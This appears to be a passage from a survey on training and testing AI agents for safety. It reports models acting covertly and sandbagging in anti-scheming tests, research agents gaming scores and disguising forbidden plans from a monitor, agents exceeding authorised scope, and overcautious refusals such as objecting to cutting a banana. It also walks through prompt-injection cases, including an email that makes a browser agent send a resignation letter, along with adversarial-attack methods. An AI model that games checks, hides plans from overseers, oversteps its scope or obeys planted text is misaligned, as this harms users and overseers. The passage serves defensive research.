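Developers train software agents on copies of real systems. To copy a shopping website, for example, they install a shop's software on their own server and fill it with invented products and customers. The agent places an order, a program checks the database for the right result, and the developer restores the original state for the next attempt. Developers also emulate tools with a program, sometimes another language model, that returns what the real tool might have returned, so an agent can practise bank transfers without a bank. Agents that run commands practise on an isolated machine, which developers delete after each run. The isolation has to work, as the incidents with misconfigured tests showed.

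*AgentRobustBench* (Zhou, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) measures how far success under clean conditions carries over to messier ones. It adds 22 kinds of fault, reported by users of real agent software or documented by researchers, to 199 short tasks that each require the right tool call. Across 21 models, typing errors and rephrased requests lowered accuracy by less than 5 percentage points. Accuracy fell by about 30 points when the first tool call returned an error, and by about 40 when tool names or descriptions were misleading. For example, models chose a tool whose name suggested it was fast or cheap even though its description listed a higher cost. Larger models were not consistently more robust.

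Zhou and colleagues then trained a small model with domain randomisation, using tasks with altered requests, tool lists and descriptions. Its accuracy on tasks with faults rose from 40.4% to 46.3%. It also became better at handling failed tool calls, which its training had not included. It gave up after an error 240 times, down from 380, but made 462 wrong calls, up from 428. The researchers attribute the improvement to greater persistence.

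Persistence can be dangerous outside such a test. The test program intercepts the first call before it has any effect, so trying again is always harmless. On a live system, a payment that timed out may have gone through, and a second attempt would then pay twice. The test also simulates access being refused, and the agent gets full marks for repeating the correct call and none for stopping. In a company's network, a refusal often means that the agent is outside its authorised scope. OpenAI named its models' persistence as one cause of the Hugging Face intrusion.

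Agents can learn similar habits from training on copied websites. If the checking program checks only whether the right kettle was ordered, an agent that buys the wrong kettle first and then the right one passes, but a real customer would pay for both. Because the developer resets the site after every run, anything the agent deletes is back for the next one. The site also usually has no other customers whose bookings the agent could cancel. Developers can correct some of this by checking the whole database for unwanted changes, making some errors permanent within a run, and including cases where the site refuses a request and the agent should stop and ask. Even then, an agent that can distinguish training from live use may behave well only during training.

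### Staged exposure

Developers can limit the harm from these remaining gaps by giving an agent more freedom only as evidence accumulates. The table outlines possible stages for a delivery robot and an agent that pays a company's invoices.

| Stage | Delivery robot | Invoice agent | Evidence needed before the next stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice | Drives in a simulator | Works in a copied accounts system | Few harmful outcomes in conditions kept out of training |
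| Observation | Proposes actions while a person drives | Drafts payments that nobody sends | Review of every serious disagreement with the person |
| Supervision | Drives with a person ready to take over | Pays after a person approves | Few takeovers or rejections that prevented harm |
| Limited independence | Drives alone on a few streets by day | Pays known suppliers small sums | Incident rates in those conditions |
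| Wider use | Adds rain, night or a new district | Adds new suppliers or larger sums | New evidence for each added condition |

*Safe Domain Randomization via Uncertainty-Aware Out-of-Distribution Detection and Policy Adaptation* (2025) describes a check made between simulation and hardware. Its developers recorded ten runs of a four-legged robot under a cautious existing policy and passed the recordings to several networks trained to predict future reward in the simulator. The networks' predictions differed by more than a set threshold, a sign that the simulated range of body weights did not cover the real robot. The developers widened that range and the range for friction until the disagreement fell below the threshold. They ran the new policy on the robot only after that, in 60-second trials on concrete, carpet and coated terrazzo, and it completed them all without failure. The paper treats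 passing the check as certifying the policy as safe, which goes too far. Ten recordings reveal only the conditions the robot met in them, and networks trained in the same simulator can agree on a wrong prediction.

A falling takeover rate is useful evidence that a robot is improving only if the supervisor's standard stays the same. *How to Learn from What a Human Would Avoid?* tracks the share of steps under human control over the latest five episodes. That share falls when the robot improves, but it also falls when the supervisor gets bored and reacts later. To check, developers can replay each takeover in a simulator without the human action to estimate whether harm would have followed, and search the remaining footage for close calls the supervisor missed. Developers also need to check approvals. The Waymo car in Austin drove past a school bus after a remote assistant gave it the wrong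 answer.

Each time an agent starts working in a wider range of conditions, it faces a new distribution shift, so a good record on dry streets by day is only limited evidence of how it will perform in rain at night. *Physical AI* recommends that developers report how much real-world practice an agent needed and how it copes with changes the simulator wasn't calibrated for. They should also measure faults in sensing, simulated physics and motors separately. If a robot's stopping distance doubles in the rain, these measurements help show whether it saw the obstacle late and needs a better camera, or skidded and needs more practice on slippery ground, before it goes out in the rain again.

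## Training agents on written rules and limits of authority

A written rule, such as "ask before deleting a file that has no backup", can cover cases that no supervisor has seen, whereas human corrections teach an agent one case at a time. But the rule has no effect until developers build it into the agent.

Developers usually train an agent on written rules in four stages. They write the rules, and then they or a language model generate situations in which the rules matter. The agent's model responds to each situation, and a judge, often another language model, compares the responses with the rules. Training then makes the better responses more likely. Suppose a user wants to free up disk space. If one response deletes the only copy of the user's photos and another asks first, the judge rates the second response higher. After thousands of such comparisons, the agent should also ask first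 in situations outside the training data, if the rule was clear, the cases were varied and the judge applied the rule correctly.

### Robot constitutions

Perlo and colleagues list a lack of semantic understanding among the causes of accidental harm by robots. Their example is a humanoid robot that puts a full glass of milk on a tilted table. Semantic safety is the ability to tell from context and common sense that an action like this would be dangerous. There are too many such dangers for anyone to list by hand, so Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025), in *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, used AI models to derive rules from everyday scenes:

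1. They took a frame from videos of robots and people doing ordinary tasks in homes and offices.
2. A Gemini model suggested a change that would make the scene dangerous, such as adding a small child next to the robot.
3. An image generator edited the picture.
4. Gemini described several contexts for the new picture and wrote desirable, neutral and undesirable instructions for each.
5. In the same step, it wrote rules that would prevent the undesirable actions.

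The contexts matter because the same action can be right for one robot and wrong for another. In one edited picture, a chainsaw lies on a table. A construction robot demolishing a wooden structure might reasonably pick it up to cut off a table leg, but a robot butler clearing away dinner should not. One of the resulting rules was "I shall never point a running chainsaw at any living being".

The researchers also drew on reports of 338,265 injuries from American hospital emergency departments in 2023. Each report is about a line long, such as a note that a 19-year-old man grabbed a hot flat iron. Gemini expanded the reports into situations with good and bad instructions. In one, a man is slicing carrots on a mandoline, and the instruction is to forget the guard. The same method can turn injury reports into rules, but the robot constitutions in the experiments used only rules from the images,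 and the injury cases served as test questions.

A program then merged the rules into a constitution, adding a rule only if the list did not already cover it and it did not conflict with the others. In a further step, a language model generated a situation in which following a rule would be wrong and amended the rule to handle it. For example, a rule that a robot may never injure a human would prevent it from performing life-saving surgery, so the amended rule requires the robot to minimise harm.

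Sermanet and colleagues put these constitutions at the start of the prompt for the robot's model, where they are easy to edit, rather than training the model on them. A factory, for example, could require its robots to freeze when people are near, a rule that a hospital could not use. But the model has to process the whole text with every request, which takes time and computing power.

### What the ASIMOV benchmark measures

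ASIMOV, the benchmark built from these cases, gives a model a situation and an instruction. The model has to answer whether the instruction is undesirable or, if it has a constitution, whether the instruction violates that constitution. The score is the percentage of answers that agree with human judgements. In a second, adversarial version, the prompt tells the model to treat good as bad and bad as good, but still obey any constitution it has. The table gives some of the results for Gemini 1.5 Pro.

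| Rules in the prompt | Length in characters | Ordinary prompt | Adversarial prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 83.6% | 33.6% |
| Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics | 370 | 85.1% | 65.1% |
| Two lines about what a good person would do, amended once | 929 | 88.8% | 61.3% |
| 128 generated rules, amended ten times | 297,982 | 87.7% | 80.9% |

The paper's main result, 84.3%, is the average of the two scores in the bottom row. With an ordinary prompt, the two-line constitution did slightly better than the one with nearly 300,000 characters. The long constitution helped mainly when the prompt reversed the model's values, because a model can follow a specific rule such as "do not leave the fenced area" without any idea of what is good. The small gains with ordinary prompts are uncertain, since the model without rules was answering a different and more ambiguous question.

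In a live test, the model watched a video feed and checked spoken instructions against a constitution. It correctly objected to using a knife on somebody's hand, but it also objected to cutting a banana, which it classified as fragile. Sermanet and colleagues conclude that rules cannot replace common sense in the model that applies them.

### Training on physical limits

According to *Gemini Robotics* (2025), Google DeepMind also trained its "embodied reasoning" models, which interpret scenes and plan for robots, on examples like those in ASIMOV. *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025) then introduced a harder benchmark, ASIMOV-2.0, which adds videos and the physical limits of particular robots.

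Among the leading models tested from September 2025, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 identified the most likely injury from a written description 92.3% of the time on average. The best score for judging whether a proposed action was safe was only 74%. Every family of models was worse at recognising risks in video than in text, and GPT-5's accuracy fell by 40%.

The most difficult task involved a robot's own limits. In one example, the robot can lift up to 10 kilograms with one arm and up to 20 with both. The model sees a picture and has to point to the objects that the robot may lift. A response counts as a violation if any point lands on a forbidden object. The models violated the limits in 38.6% to 75% of cases.

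Jindal and colleagues reduced this rate with only 200 training examples. Each example contained a picture, a limit and a worked answer that listed every object, marked whether each one met the limit and pointed only to those that did. They first trained a Gemini robotics model to imitate these answers, then used reinforcement learning with a penalty for pointing at a forbidden object. The trained model had the lowest violation rate of the models compared, and its written reasoning was half as long as before.

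A model could avoid every violation by pointing at nothing, so the researchers also measured ordinary pointing accuracy. The training did not significantly change it. But the same process generated the training and test pictures, so the result is weaker evidence of how a model would behave in a real kitchen, where the lighting is worse and the model can't see how heavy a cardboard box is.

### From judging a hazard to moving safely

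A robot can judge a hazard correctly and still move dangerously, partly because one model often judges the hazard while another controls the movement. Gemini Robotics ER 2, which Google released on 30 July 2026, plans tasks and talks to people but leaves the movements to a separate vision-language-action model. The planner may correctly choose a path around a child when the robot is carrying a pan of hot oil, but the movement model may still swing the handle too wide.

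*Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) announces a new benchmark, ASIMOV-Agentic, that tests the planner's part in this arrangement. The benchmark measures whether the planner refuses unsafe tool calls, predicts whether a task is possible and asks for human help when uncertain. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026), which presents the developer's own results, reports that the model stopped a humanoid robot when somebody came near and resumed work only once the area was clear. It also reports that the model outperformed its predecessor and other leading models at following physical limits and detecting people nearby.

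The model also made timing errors, which averaged 0.96 seconds when Hansen and Xu asked it to find the moment of a key event in a video, such as when to stop pouring coffee. A robot hand moving at half a metre a second would travel almost half a metre in that time. A robot therefore needs a faster safeguard for movements near people, and *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) describes separate low-level systems for avoiding collisions.

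Tests of completed movements confirm that a robot can complete a task successfully without doing it safely. *SafeVLA-Bench* (2026) records a simulated robot's whole run and checks it against rules for the surroundings, the objects it handles and the robot itself. Each rule gives a safety margin, and the smallest margin decides the result. For example, if the limit on contact force is 20 newtons and the robot briefly presses with 26 while moving a cup, its margin is −6 newtons and the run counts as unsafe, even if the cup arrives unbroken.

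*When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026) reports benchmark results in which robot policies with over 90% success on tabletop tasks were unsafe in 18% to 28% of runs. In RoboCasa, another set of simulated tasks, 38% to 56% of successful runs broke at least one safety rule. The simulated scenes contained no people, so these figures do not include collisions with them, and the rules did not cover burns or spilled liquids. Letting one model do everything would not necessarily make robots safer. In another test the paper describes, a leading AI model controlled a robot's gripper directly, and the researchers stopped the trials on real hardware after unsafe actions damaged the equipment.

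Developers can check both a robot's proposed actions and its control commands. *Towards Agentic Robots* (2026) lists systems for each. RoboSafe checks a proposed action against the robot's recent history and can block it or request a new plan. CORE marks dangerous regions in the robot's view and filters the control commands. To keep a hot drink away from a child, a robot needs the first kind of check so that it doesn't offer the child the cup, and the second so that it doesn't carry the cup over the child's head.

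### Deliberative alignment

Software agents act through text, so the model that reasons about a rule is usually the one that issues the tool call. In deliberative alignment, which Guan and colleagues at OpenAI introduced in 2024, developers train the model to recall the relevant rules and reason about them before it acts:

1. Developers write a specification that explains the rules and the reasons for them.
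2. A model receives a request together with the relevant rules, reasons about how they apply and answers.
3. A judge with access to the rules scores the results, and developers keep the best ones.
4. They delete the rules from the prompts and train the model on the remaining requests, reasoning and answers.
5. The model then practises by reinforcement learning, with the judge scoring its answers.

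Because the prompts no longer contain the rules, the model must learn them to reproduce the reasoning. It then needs no long constitution in its prompt, but developers must retrain it when they change a rule. In the last stage, Guan and colleagues hid the model's reasoning from the judge. If the judge had scored the reasoning too, the model could have learned to write reassuring reasoning without changing its behaviour.

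Jindal and colleagues cite the method as evidence that reasoning can make a model harder to manipulate and less likely to refuse harmless requests. They also cite research that found a trade-off between safety training and reasoning ability, so the benefit may depend on the model and the training.

In 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, used this method to train models not to act covertly. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* defines covert actions broadly to include secretly breaking rules and deliberately doing badly in a test. The specification prohibited such actions and required the model to be open about its reasoning and to report conflicts between its instructions and the rules.

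The researchers then tested the models in more than 180 environments, grouped into 26 evaluations that differed greatly from the training. The rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% for OpenAI's o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for the smaller o4-mini. The environments gave the models reasons to act covertly, so these rates do not predict how often they would do so in ordinary use.

Some serious misbehaviour remained. The training largely stopped a model from pursuing a hidden goal that researchers had deliberately given it, but further adversarial testing still produced failures. The models often recognised that they were being tested, which made them misbehave less, so the training may have had less effect than the figures suggest. Both the training and the analysis relied on reasoning that people could read, and people may not be able to read the reasoning of later models.

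### When to ask: "clear out the old files"

An agent can be completely open about its actions and still do something its user did not want. Suppose an employee tells an agent to "clear out the old files" on a shared drive. The agent finds 200 files that nobody has opened for two years, of which 180 are temporary exports and 20 are signed contracts. It estimates a 90% chance that the employee wants all 200 deleted and a 10% chance that the employee wants to keep the contracts.

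If there is no backup, replacing the contracts would take 600 minutes of work. The expected loss from deleting everything without asking is therefore 0.1 × 600 = 60 minutes, while one question about the contracts takes the employee 2 minutes, so the agent should ask. If the drive keeps deleted files for a month and restoring the contracts takes 10 minutes, the expected loss is only 1 minute, and the agent can delete the files and tell the employee how to get them back.

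More generally, let p be the chance that the agent has misunderstood, H the harm if it has and c the cost of a question. If the answer would settle the matter, the agent should ask when:

pH > c

Asking too often also wastes time. If the agent asks about each file separately and each answer takes half a minute, the employee spends 100 minutes on questions, more than the expected time lost by not asking at all. If the employee gets bored and approves the contracts without reading, the total expected time lost rises to 160 minutes. The agent should instead ask one question that lists the contracts separately from the exports.

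Rules that require an agent to ask first can also be badly written. One of the constitutions from Sermanet and colleagues sensibly requires a robot to seek clarification when instructions are unclear, but it also requires the robot to "obtain consent before performing any actions". A robot that followed the second rule literally would have to ask before every routine action, such as picking up each sock.

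Developers can train an agent to ask well by simulating users whose real wishes are hidden from it. The agent loses a set number of points for each question and more for causing harm. These penalties have to be realistic. If the agent loses 2 points for a question and only 10 for deleting a user's contracts by mistake, a 10% risk of that mistake has an expected loss of 1 point, so the agent learns not to ask. If there is no penalty for questions, it has no reason to stop asking. The simulated users must also sometimes refuse. If they always say yes, their answers never change what the agent should do, so it learns not to ask.

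Developers also need to judge the decision separately from its result. In the example, deleting all 200 files without asking turns out well nine times in ten, so a score based on one result would usually reward it. *When the World Is the Test Suite* describes SafeActBench, a benchmark that scores an action on whether the evidence available at the time justified it, whatever happened afterwards.

### Staying within authorised scope

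Asking the user does not help if the user lacks the authority to agree. If the contracts belong to the legal department, the employee's "yes" does not permit the agent to delete them. The agent has to leave them alone or ask someone who can authorise the deletion. The gym assistant that removed a stranger from a waiting list had a similar problem, because its user could give up only his own place.

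Training an agent to stay within its authority requires pairs of cases in which the same action is allowed in one and forbidden in the other. For example, the agent is allowed to cancel its user's booking but not a stranger's. If every cancellation in the training data is forbidden, the agent may learn not to cancel anything.

Developers should include tasks that the agent cannot complete within its scope. As the incidents at OpenAI showed, rewarding only success on such tasks favours cheating. Suppose an agent earns 1 point for apparent success and 0.3 points for stopping and reporting honestly that it could not finish. If it completes the task by exceeding its scope, the judge detects this with probability d and deducts 2 points instead of awarding 1. The expected reward for exceeding its scope is:

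(1 − d) × 1 − 2d = 1 − 3d

This is below 0.3 only if d is above about 0.23. If the judge detects one breach in ten, exceeding the scope earns 0.7 points on average, so training will encourage it despite the rule.

A bigger reward for honest reports would make breaches less attractive, but it could also make the agent give up too early. Suppose success earns 1 point, an honest report earns 0.3, and the agent has a 25% chance of solving a task by permitted means. If it can still report honestly after failing, trying first gains 0.25 × (1 − 0.3) = 0.175 points over reporting immediately. If honest reports earned 0.9 points, trying would gain only 0.025, and any larger deduction for time would make it better to quit.

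Training is most useful where a list of permitted actions would be too coarse. An agent that should never access the payroll system is safer without a password for it, even if it has learned the rules well.

### Automated alignment researchers

Choosing training data and rewards takes researchers a long time. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tested whether AI agents could do this work for ten kinds of failure, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false beliefs), power seeking, reward hacking and prompt injection.

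For each failure, five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours to improve a small language model. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method and described it in a short paper before seeing any results. After a monitoring model approved the code, the agent trained the small model for about 30 minutes on one graphics processor, and a separate program scored it. The agents could see one another's results but were not allowed to copy answers from stronger models or use test data.

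The score for each test was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

share closed = (new score − old score) / (1 − old score)

If a model's score rises from 60% to 80%, the method has closed half of the gap to 100%. The agents tried to maximise the geometric mean of the share of the gap closed on each of three to five tests. With three tests, this is the cube root of the product of the three shares. A method that closes half the gap on two tests and none on the third therefore scores zero, so the agents could not succeed by improving on just one test.

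For all ten failures, the agents' best-scoring method also improved the model's result on a test the agents had never seen. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger and to nearly all of the simulated conversations designed to provoke the failures. However, in two comparisons on sycophancy, the full team of agents closed only 23% and 29% of the gap.

Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 experienced safety researchers, covering seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. The conditions were unequal, and Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison. The researchers had up to eight hours to develop an idea and could not revise it after seeing results, while the agents' result was the best of about 150 scored methods.

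In another experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 produced training data for an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, its best dataset of roughly 2,400 examples brought the early version to 65% on a combined test of the ten failures. The released version, after Anthropic's full training, scored 72%. The early version had already had some alignment training, and Chen and colleagues caution that the result covers only these ten failures.

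A monitor found that the agents broke the rules of their task in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In 26 of these, the agent resubmitted the same method in the hope of a luckier score. Ten involved training data that copied a test's format, and in eight the agent tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the reviewer. Some attempts fell into more than one group. None of the 39 became a reported method, but the monitor may have missed other cheating.

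*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) warns that even if the agents are honest, alignment research that is hard to supervise may contain systematic errors that neither people nor agents notice. Developers would then be wrongly confident in a model. Chen and colleagues reduced this risk by setting the tests in advance, but that is possible only for failures that people already know how to measure.

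### OpenAI's decision on GPT-6.1 Astra

The ten failures did not include exceeding authorised scope. In September 2026, OpenAI shelved the planned October release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

The decision is consistent with the automated researchers' results, but it suggests where their method would have difficulty. Their simulated conversations lasted at most five turns. An agent may stay within its scope for five turns and then, after hours of failed attempts, try a password it finds in another department's files. Chen and colleagues expect some of the harder failures to appear only when agents work for days. If each test took two days, five agents would complete five tests, rather than about 150, in 48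 hours.

GPT-6.1 Astra's failures also can't be compared directly with the 0.4% rate that Apollo Research and OpenAI measured for o3. That experiment counted covert actions, but an agent can exceed its scope openly. For example, an agent that deletes the legal department's contracts and lists them accurately in its report has exceeded its scope without hiding anything.

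## Training agents to ignore planted instructions

An agent trained to stay within its authorised scope also has to recognise which instructions come from the person who set that scope. In a prompt injection, someone places text or signs in the agent's surroundings that the agent mistakes for its user's instructions. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a test on the company's browser agent. An email in the user's inbox contained an order to send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. When the user asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent read the email and sent the resignation letter.

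### Why agents confuse information with commands

A language model receives the developer's instructions, the user's request and the contents of a web page as one sequence of tokens, and the same network processes all of them. So it lacks the barrier found in a well-written database program, which never executes the text that a customer types into a form.

Developers therefore train the model to rank the developer's instructions above the user's, and the user's above any text that arrives through a tool. Because the model only learns this ranking, it can misapply it. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes one kind of attack in which the planted text imitates the model's own reasoning, and the model continues as if it had reached the planted conclusion itself.

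The agent can't simply ignore the web page. Hashmi, Ranjan and colleagues (2026) point out in *AdvSim2Real* that the page also holds the values and controls the task requires. If a shop's page says "enter your postcode to see delivery times", the agent should follow that instruction. A robotaxi must likewise obey stop signs and police officers, although neither is its user. The agent has to judge whether following an instruction serves the user's task, which is much harder than recognising an instruction.

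Attackers can plant text in many places in open environments, including shared documents, calendar invitations and forum posts. Text planted once on a public page can reach every agent that reads the page, so the attacker does not need to choose a victim.

### Adversarial training

Adversarial training repeats a cycle of attack and repair:

1. An automated opponent, usually another language model, writes text to plant in the agent's surroundings.
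2. The agent attempts its task with that text in place.
3. A judge checks whether the text misdirected the agent and whether the agent finished the user's task.
4. Developers add the failures to the training data and retrain the agent.
5. The opponent looks for weaknesses in the retrained agent.

Let A be the set of texts that the opponent is able to plant, and let L(π, x, a) be the chance that policy π follows planted text a or fails task x. Training looks for the policy that solves:

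min over π of E[ max over a in A of L(π, x, a) ]

E is the average over tasks. The developers want the policy that fails least often when the opponent picks the most damaging text for each task.

Suppose one agent always resists two of three planted texts but follows the third 60% of the time, while a second agent follows each of the three 25% of the time. The first agent has the lower average, 20%. But an opponent would always use the text that works best, so the first agent would follow the planted text 60% of the time and the second 25%.

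Nobody can try every possible text, so in practice the maximum is only the worst case the opponent has found, and a stronger opponent may find a worse one.

Wallace and colleagues trained such an opponent, GPT-Red, with about as much computing power as OpenAI uses for reinforcement learning on a recent production model. GPT-Red may alter one tool response or a few unprotected files. It can test drafts on the defending model and revise them, and it earns a reward only if the final attack succeeds within these limits. The defending models earn their reward for both resisting the attack and completing the original task. Rewarding resistance alone could teach a model to stop work whenever a page looked suspicious.

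In early experiments with a single defender, the opponent often settled on a narrow class of attacks, so the researchers trained it against many defenders at once. They then tried it on a working system, an AI-run vending machine in OpenAI's office. The opponent got the machine to cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents and to cancel another customer's order.

OpenAI used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. When the attacks imitated the model's reasoning in chat messages, GPT-5.6 resisted 95.9% of them, compared with 5.2% for GPT-5.1. It did less well on attacks and types of task that the researchers had kept out of training, resisting between just over 50% and 89%, depending on the test.

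### Variety in the training attacks

Training an agent on more attacks does not necessarily make it more robust. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) describes how researchers retrained copies of a small model, each on attacks from one of two automated tools. One tool had found 7,132 working attacks and the other 4,282. When tested against three unfamiliar attacks, the copy trained on the larger collection followed planted instructions in up to 19 of 40 tasks, and the other copy in up to 11.

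Forty tasks is a small sample, and the researchers chose tasks on which the original model was already weak. Even so, the larger collection gave the weaker defence in three of their four set-ups. They attribute this partly to repetition, because a tool that finds one successful trick tends to reword it thousands of times.

The PIPETTE training system gives the opponent an extra reward for a working attack that uses a new technique. It also trains the agent to check before each action whether it serves the user's request. Opponents that revised their attacks over about 250 tries still succeeded on up to 10% of the 40 weak tasks.

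Hashmi and colleagues also vary the tasks, because an agent learns little from tasks it always solves. One model writes web tasks that the agent completes about half the time, and an opponent plants one instruction during a run. The program replays a successful run up to a chosen step, inserts the instruction, and rewards the opponent only if the rest of the run fails, to avoid rewarding it for the agent's ordinary mistakes.

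All of this takes place in a world model that predicts web pages. The agent's completion rate without attacks rose from 75% to 81%. Under attack from Kimi-K3, a model that was not used in the training, it rose from 23% to 31%, so the agent still failed more than two-thirds of the tasks. The attacks may have made some of those tasks impossible by changing the page, but the researchers did not check this.

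### Measured success rates

Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 gives results against opponents that adapt their attacks. The table shows the results with extended reasoning turned on.

| Setting | Attempts per scenario | Successful attempts | Scenarios with a success | Successful attempts with safeguards | Scenarios with a success, with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 200 | 0.56% | 13 of 40 | 0.18% | 4 of 40 |
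| Computer use | 200 | 0.54% | 1 of 14 | 0.25% | 1 of 14 |
| Web browser | 10 | 3.70% | 11 of 129 | 0% | 0 of 129 |

In all three settings, the safeguards included a probe that checks incoming text for planted instructions. The browser agent also had a classifier that blocks dangerous actions. The opponents could practise on the test scenarios or study attacks already tuned to them, an advantage that real attackers usually lack.

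An agent that resists planted instructions in one setting can still follow them in another. Without safeguards, Claude Mythos 5 followed planted instructions in 0.45% of coding attempts and 29.7% of browser attempts. The smaller Claude Sonnet 5 did so in 0.93% of browser attempts, so a more capable model is not necessarily harder to misdirect.

Anthropic also tested models on 1,130 fixed attacks from a public competition. The chance of at least one successful attack within 15 attempts was 2.0% for Opus 5 and 20.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol, the most capable version of GPT-5.6. The older GPT-5.5 had almost the same result as Sol, 20.8%, which is hard to reconcile with the large improvement OpenAI reports.

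The choice of attacks may explain part of the difference. Wallace and colleagues found that GPT-5.6 resisted every human-written attack from an earlier competition, whereas Anthropic's test used attacks chosen because they worked on several models. Anthropic is also a competitor and helped build the benchmark, so its comparison needs independent confirmation.

Developers are difficult to compare. In June 2026, VentureBeat found that OpenAI's published test for GPT-5.5 covered one setting and known attacks, and that Google had published no injection results for its Gemini 3 models. PromptArmor, a security vendor, claims that attacks in *FrontierBreach*, its benchmark of office tasks, succeeded against leading models from every provider, but it has a commercial interest in that finding.

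A low attack success rate also matters less if the agent stops being useful. After retraining with PIPETTE, the model completed 65% of tasks when there were no attacks, up from 62%. PromptGuard, a tool that discards any document it flags, blocked slightly more attacks than PIPETTE in one comparison, but the agent using it finished only 16% of users' tasks because it had lost the data it needed. Anthropic does not report how often its safeguards block harmless actions alongside its browser results.

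### Repeated attempts

If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is:

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

An agent that resists 99% of attacks will probably fail at least once against someone who makes 100 independent attempts, because the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%.

Real attempts are not independent, partly because some tasks are much easier to attack than others. Suppose an agent always follows planted text in one task out of 100 and never does in the rest. Its average failure rate is 1%, and a hundred attempts on a randomly chosen task still give an attacker only a 1% chance of success, but an attacker who finds the weak task succeeds every time.

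In Opus 5's computer-use tests, about 15 of 2,800 attacks succeeded, all in the same one of 14 scenarios. If every attack had had the same independent chance of success, the attacker would have succeeded at least once in about nine scenarios. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports success rates against Opus 4.5 of 4.7% with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred. If each attempt had had an independent 4.7% chance, the rates would have been about 38% with ten and 99% with a hundred.

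Other kinds of dependence between attempts help the attacker. Wallace and colleagues found that an attacker that revised its attack after each failure succeeded more often than one that made the same number of independent attempts. A text that misdirects one copy of an agent will probably also misdirect other copies. But repeated attempts give the developer more chances to notice the attack.

### Misleading signs and objects

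Attackers can mislead an embodied agent by changing what its cameras see. Li and colleagues list RP2, a well-known example from 2018, among physical attacks on perception. In the RP2 study, Eykholt and colleagues put black and white stickers on a real stop sign so that an image classifier would read it as a different sign. The classifier made the intended mistake in all the laboratory images and in about 85% of video frames filmed from a moving car.

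The researchers had full access to the classifier when they designed the stickers, and they tested the classifier alone. A complete car might have stopped anyway because its map showed a stop sign at that junction. A map gives less protection at roadworks, where the signs are temporary.

A robot whose model can read is exposed both to wrong labels, like those the stickers caused, and to prompt injection, since it might follow words on a poster as an instruction. Feng and colleagues warn that checks on the meaning of a plan may not catch an attack on perception. If the perception software misreads a stop sign as a higher speed limit, "continue through the junction" looks reasonable.

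Developers can include altered images in adversarial training. GPT-Red can generate pictures containing planted instructions, but Wallace and colleagues say it has had less training on images than on text. Its results on emails and web pages are therefore weak evidence of how well it would work with instructions planted on street signs.

### Separating commands from data

OpenAI does not expect prompt injection to ever be fully solved, and compares it to scams aimed at people. Training only makes an agent less likely to follow planted instructions, so developers also look for designs in which those instructions cannot determine the agent's actions.

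The simplest approach, used in StruQ, is to put reserved markers between instructions and data and train the model to follow only the instructions. Hashmi and colleagues cite research in which attackers got past this defence by adapting to the trained model. The model still reads both parts, so whether it keeps them separate depends on what it has learned.

A stricter design uses an ordinary program to control two models. Debenedetti and colleagues described a design of this kind, CaMeL, in 2025. Suppose a user asks an agent to pay the plumber's latest invoice. A planning model receives only this request and writes the steps: find the invoice, extract the amount and pay it to the plumber's saved account. A reading model with no tools then opens the invoice and returns a number. If the invoice also contains an instruction to forward the user's emails, it has no effect, because the plan has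 no such step and the reading model cannot add one. An attacker could still falsify the amount, so the program should require the user's approval before making an unusually large payment.

This protection is stronger than training, but it suits fewer tasks. A browser agent cannot plan forty clicks on a website it has not yet seen. If a user asks the agent to do everything on a list that a colleague has emailed, the agent has to take its plan from untrusted text.

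Browsers normally prevent one website from reading another's data, but an agent logged in to both can carry data between them. Darinor's *The Same-Origin Policy Is Only as Strong as Your Browser Agent* (2026) reports that University of Washington researchers tested seven browsers with built-in agents and found that, in four of them, an instruction planted on one page could make the agent read data from another site.

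Developers can add detectors for planted text, but these are hard to evaluate. *BrowseSafe++* (2026), a collection of 38,675 attacked web pages, responded to weaknesses in earlier collections that let a detector score well by learning differences in topic or writing style.

For tasks that need a flexible agent, developers and users can limit what it could do after a successful attack by restricting its actions to a permitted list and limiting its access to accounts. Anthropic considers attacks especially dangerous when an agent can both read private data and act on the user's behalf. OpenAI recommends using its browser agent without logging in to websites whenever the task allows it. A logged-out agent comparing hotel prices might still try to follow a planted instruction to forward the user's emails, but it would have no access to the inbox.

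## How much evidence tests can give

Developers can train an agent carefully and restrict what it can reach, but they still have to find out how often it causes harm. Even a fairly dangerous agent rarely causes serious harm, so a clean test record can be very weak evidence that the agent is safe.

Suppose a delivery robot crosses 1,000 roads without hitting anybody. If its chance of a collision at each crossing is p, and the crossings are independent, its chance of a clean record over n crossings is (1 − p)ⁿ. Statisticians commonly look for the value of p at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

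(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

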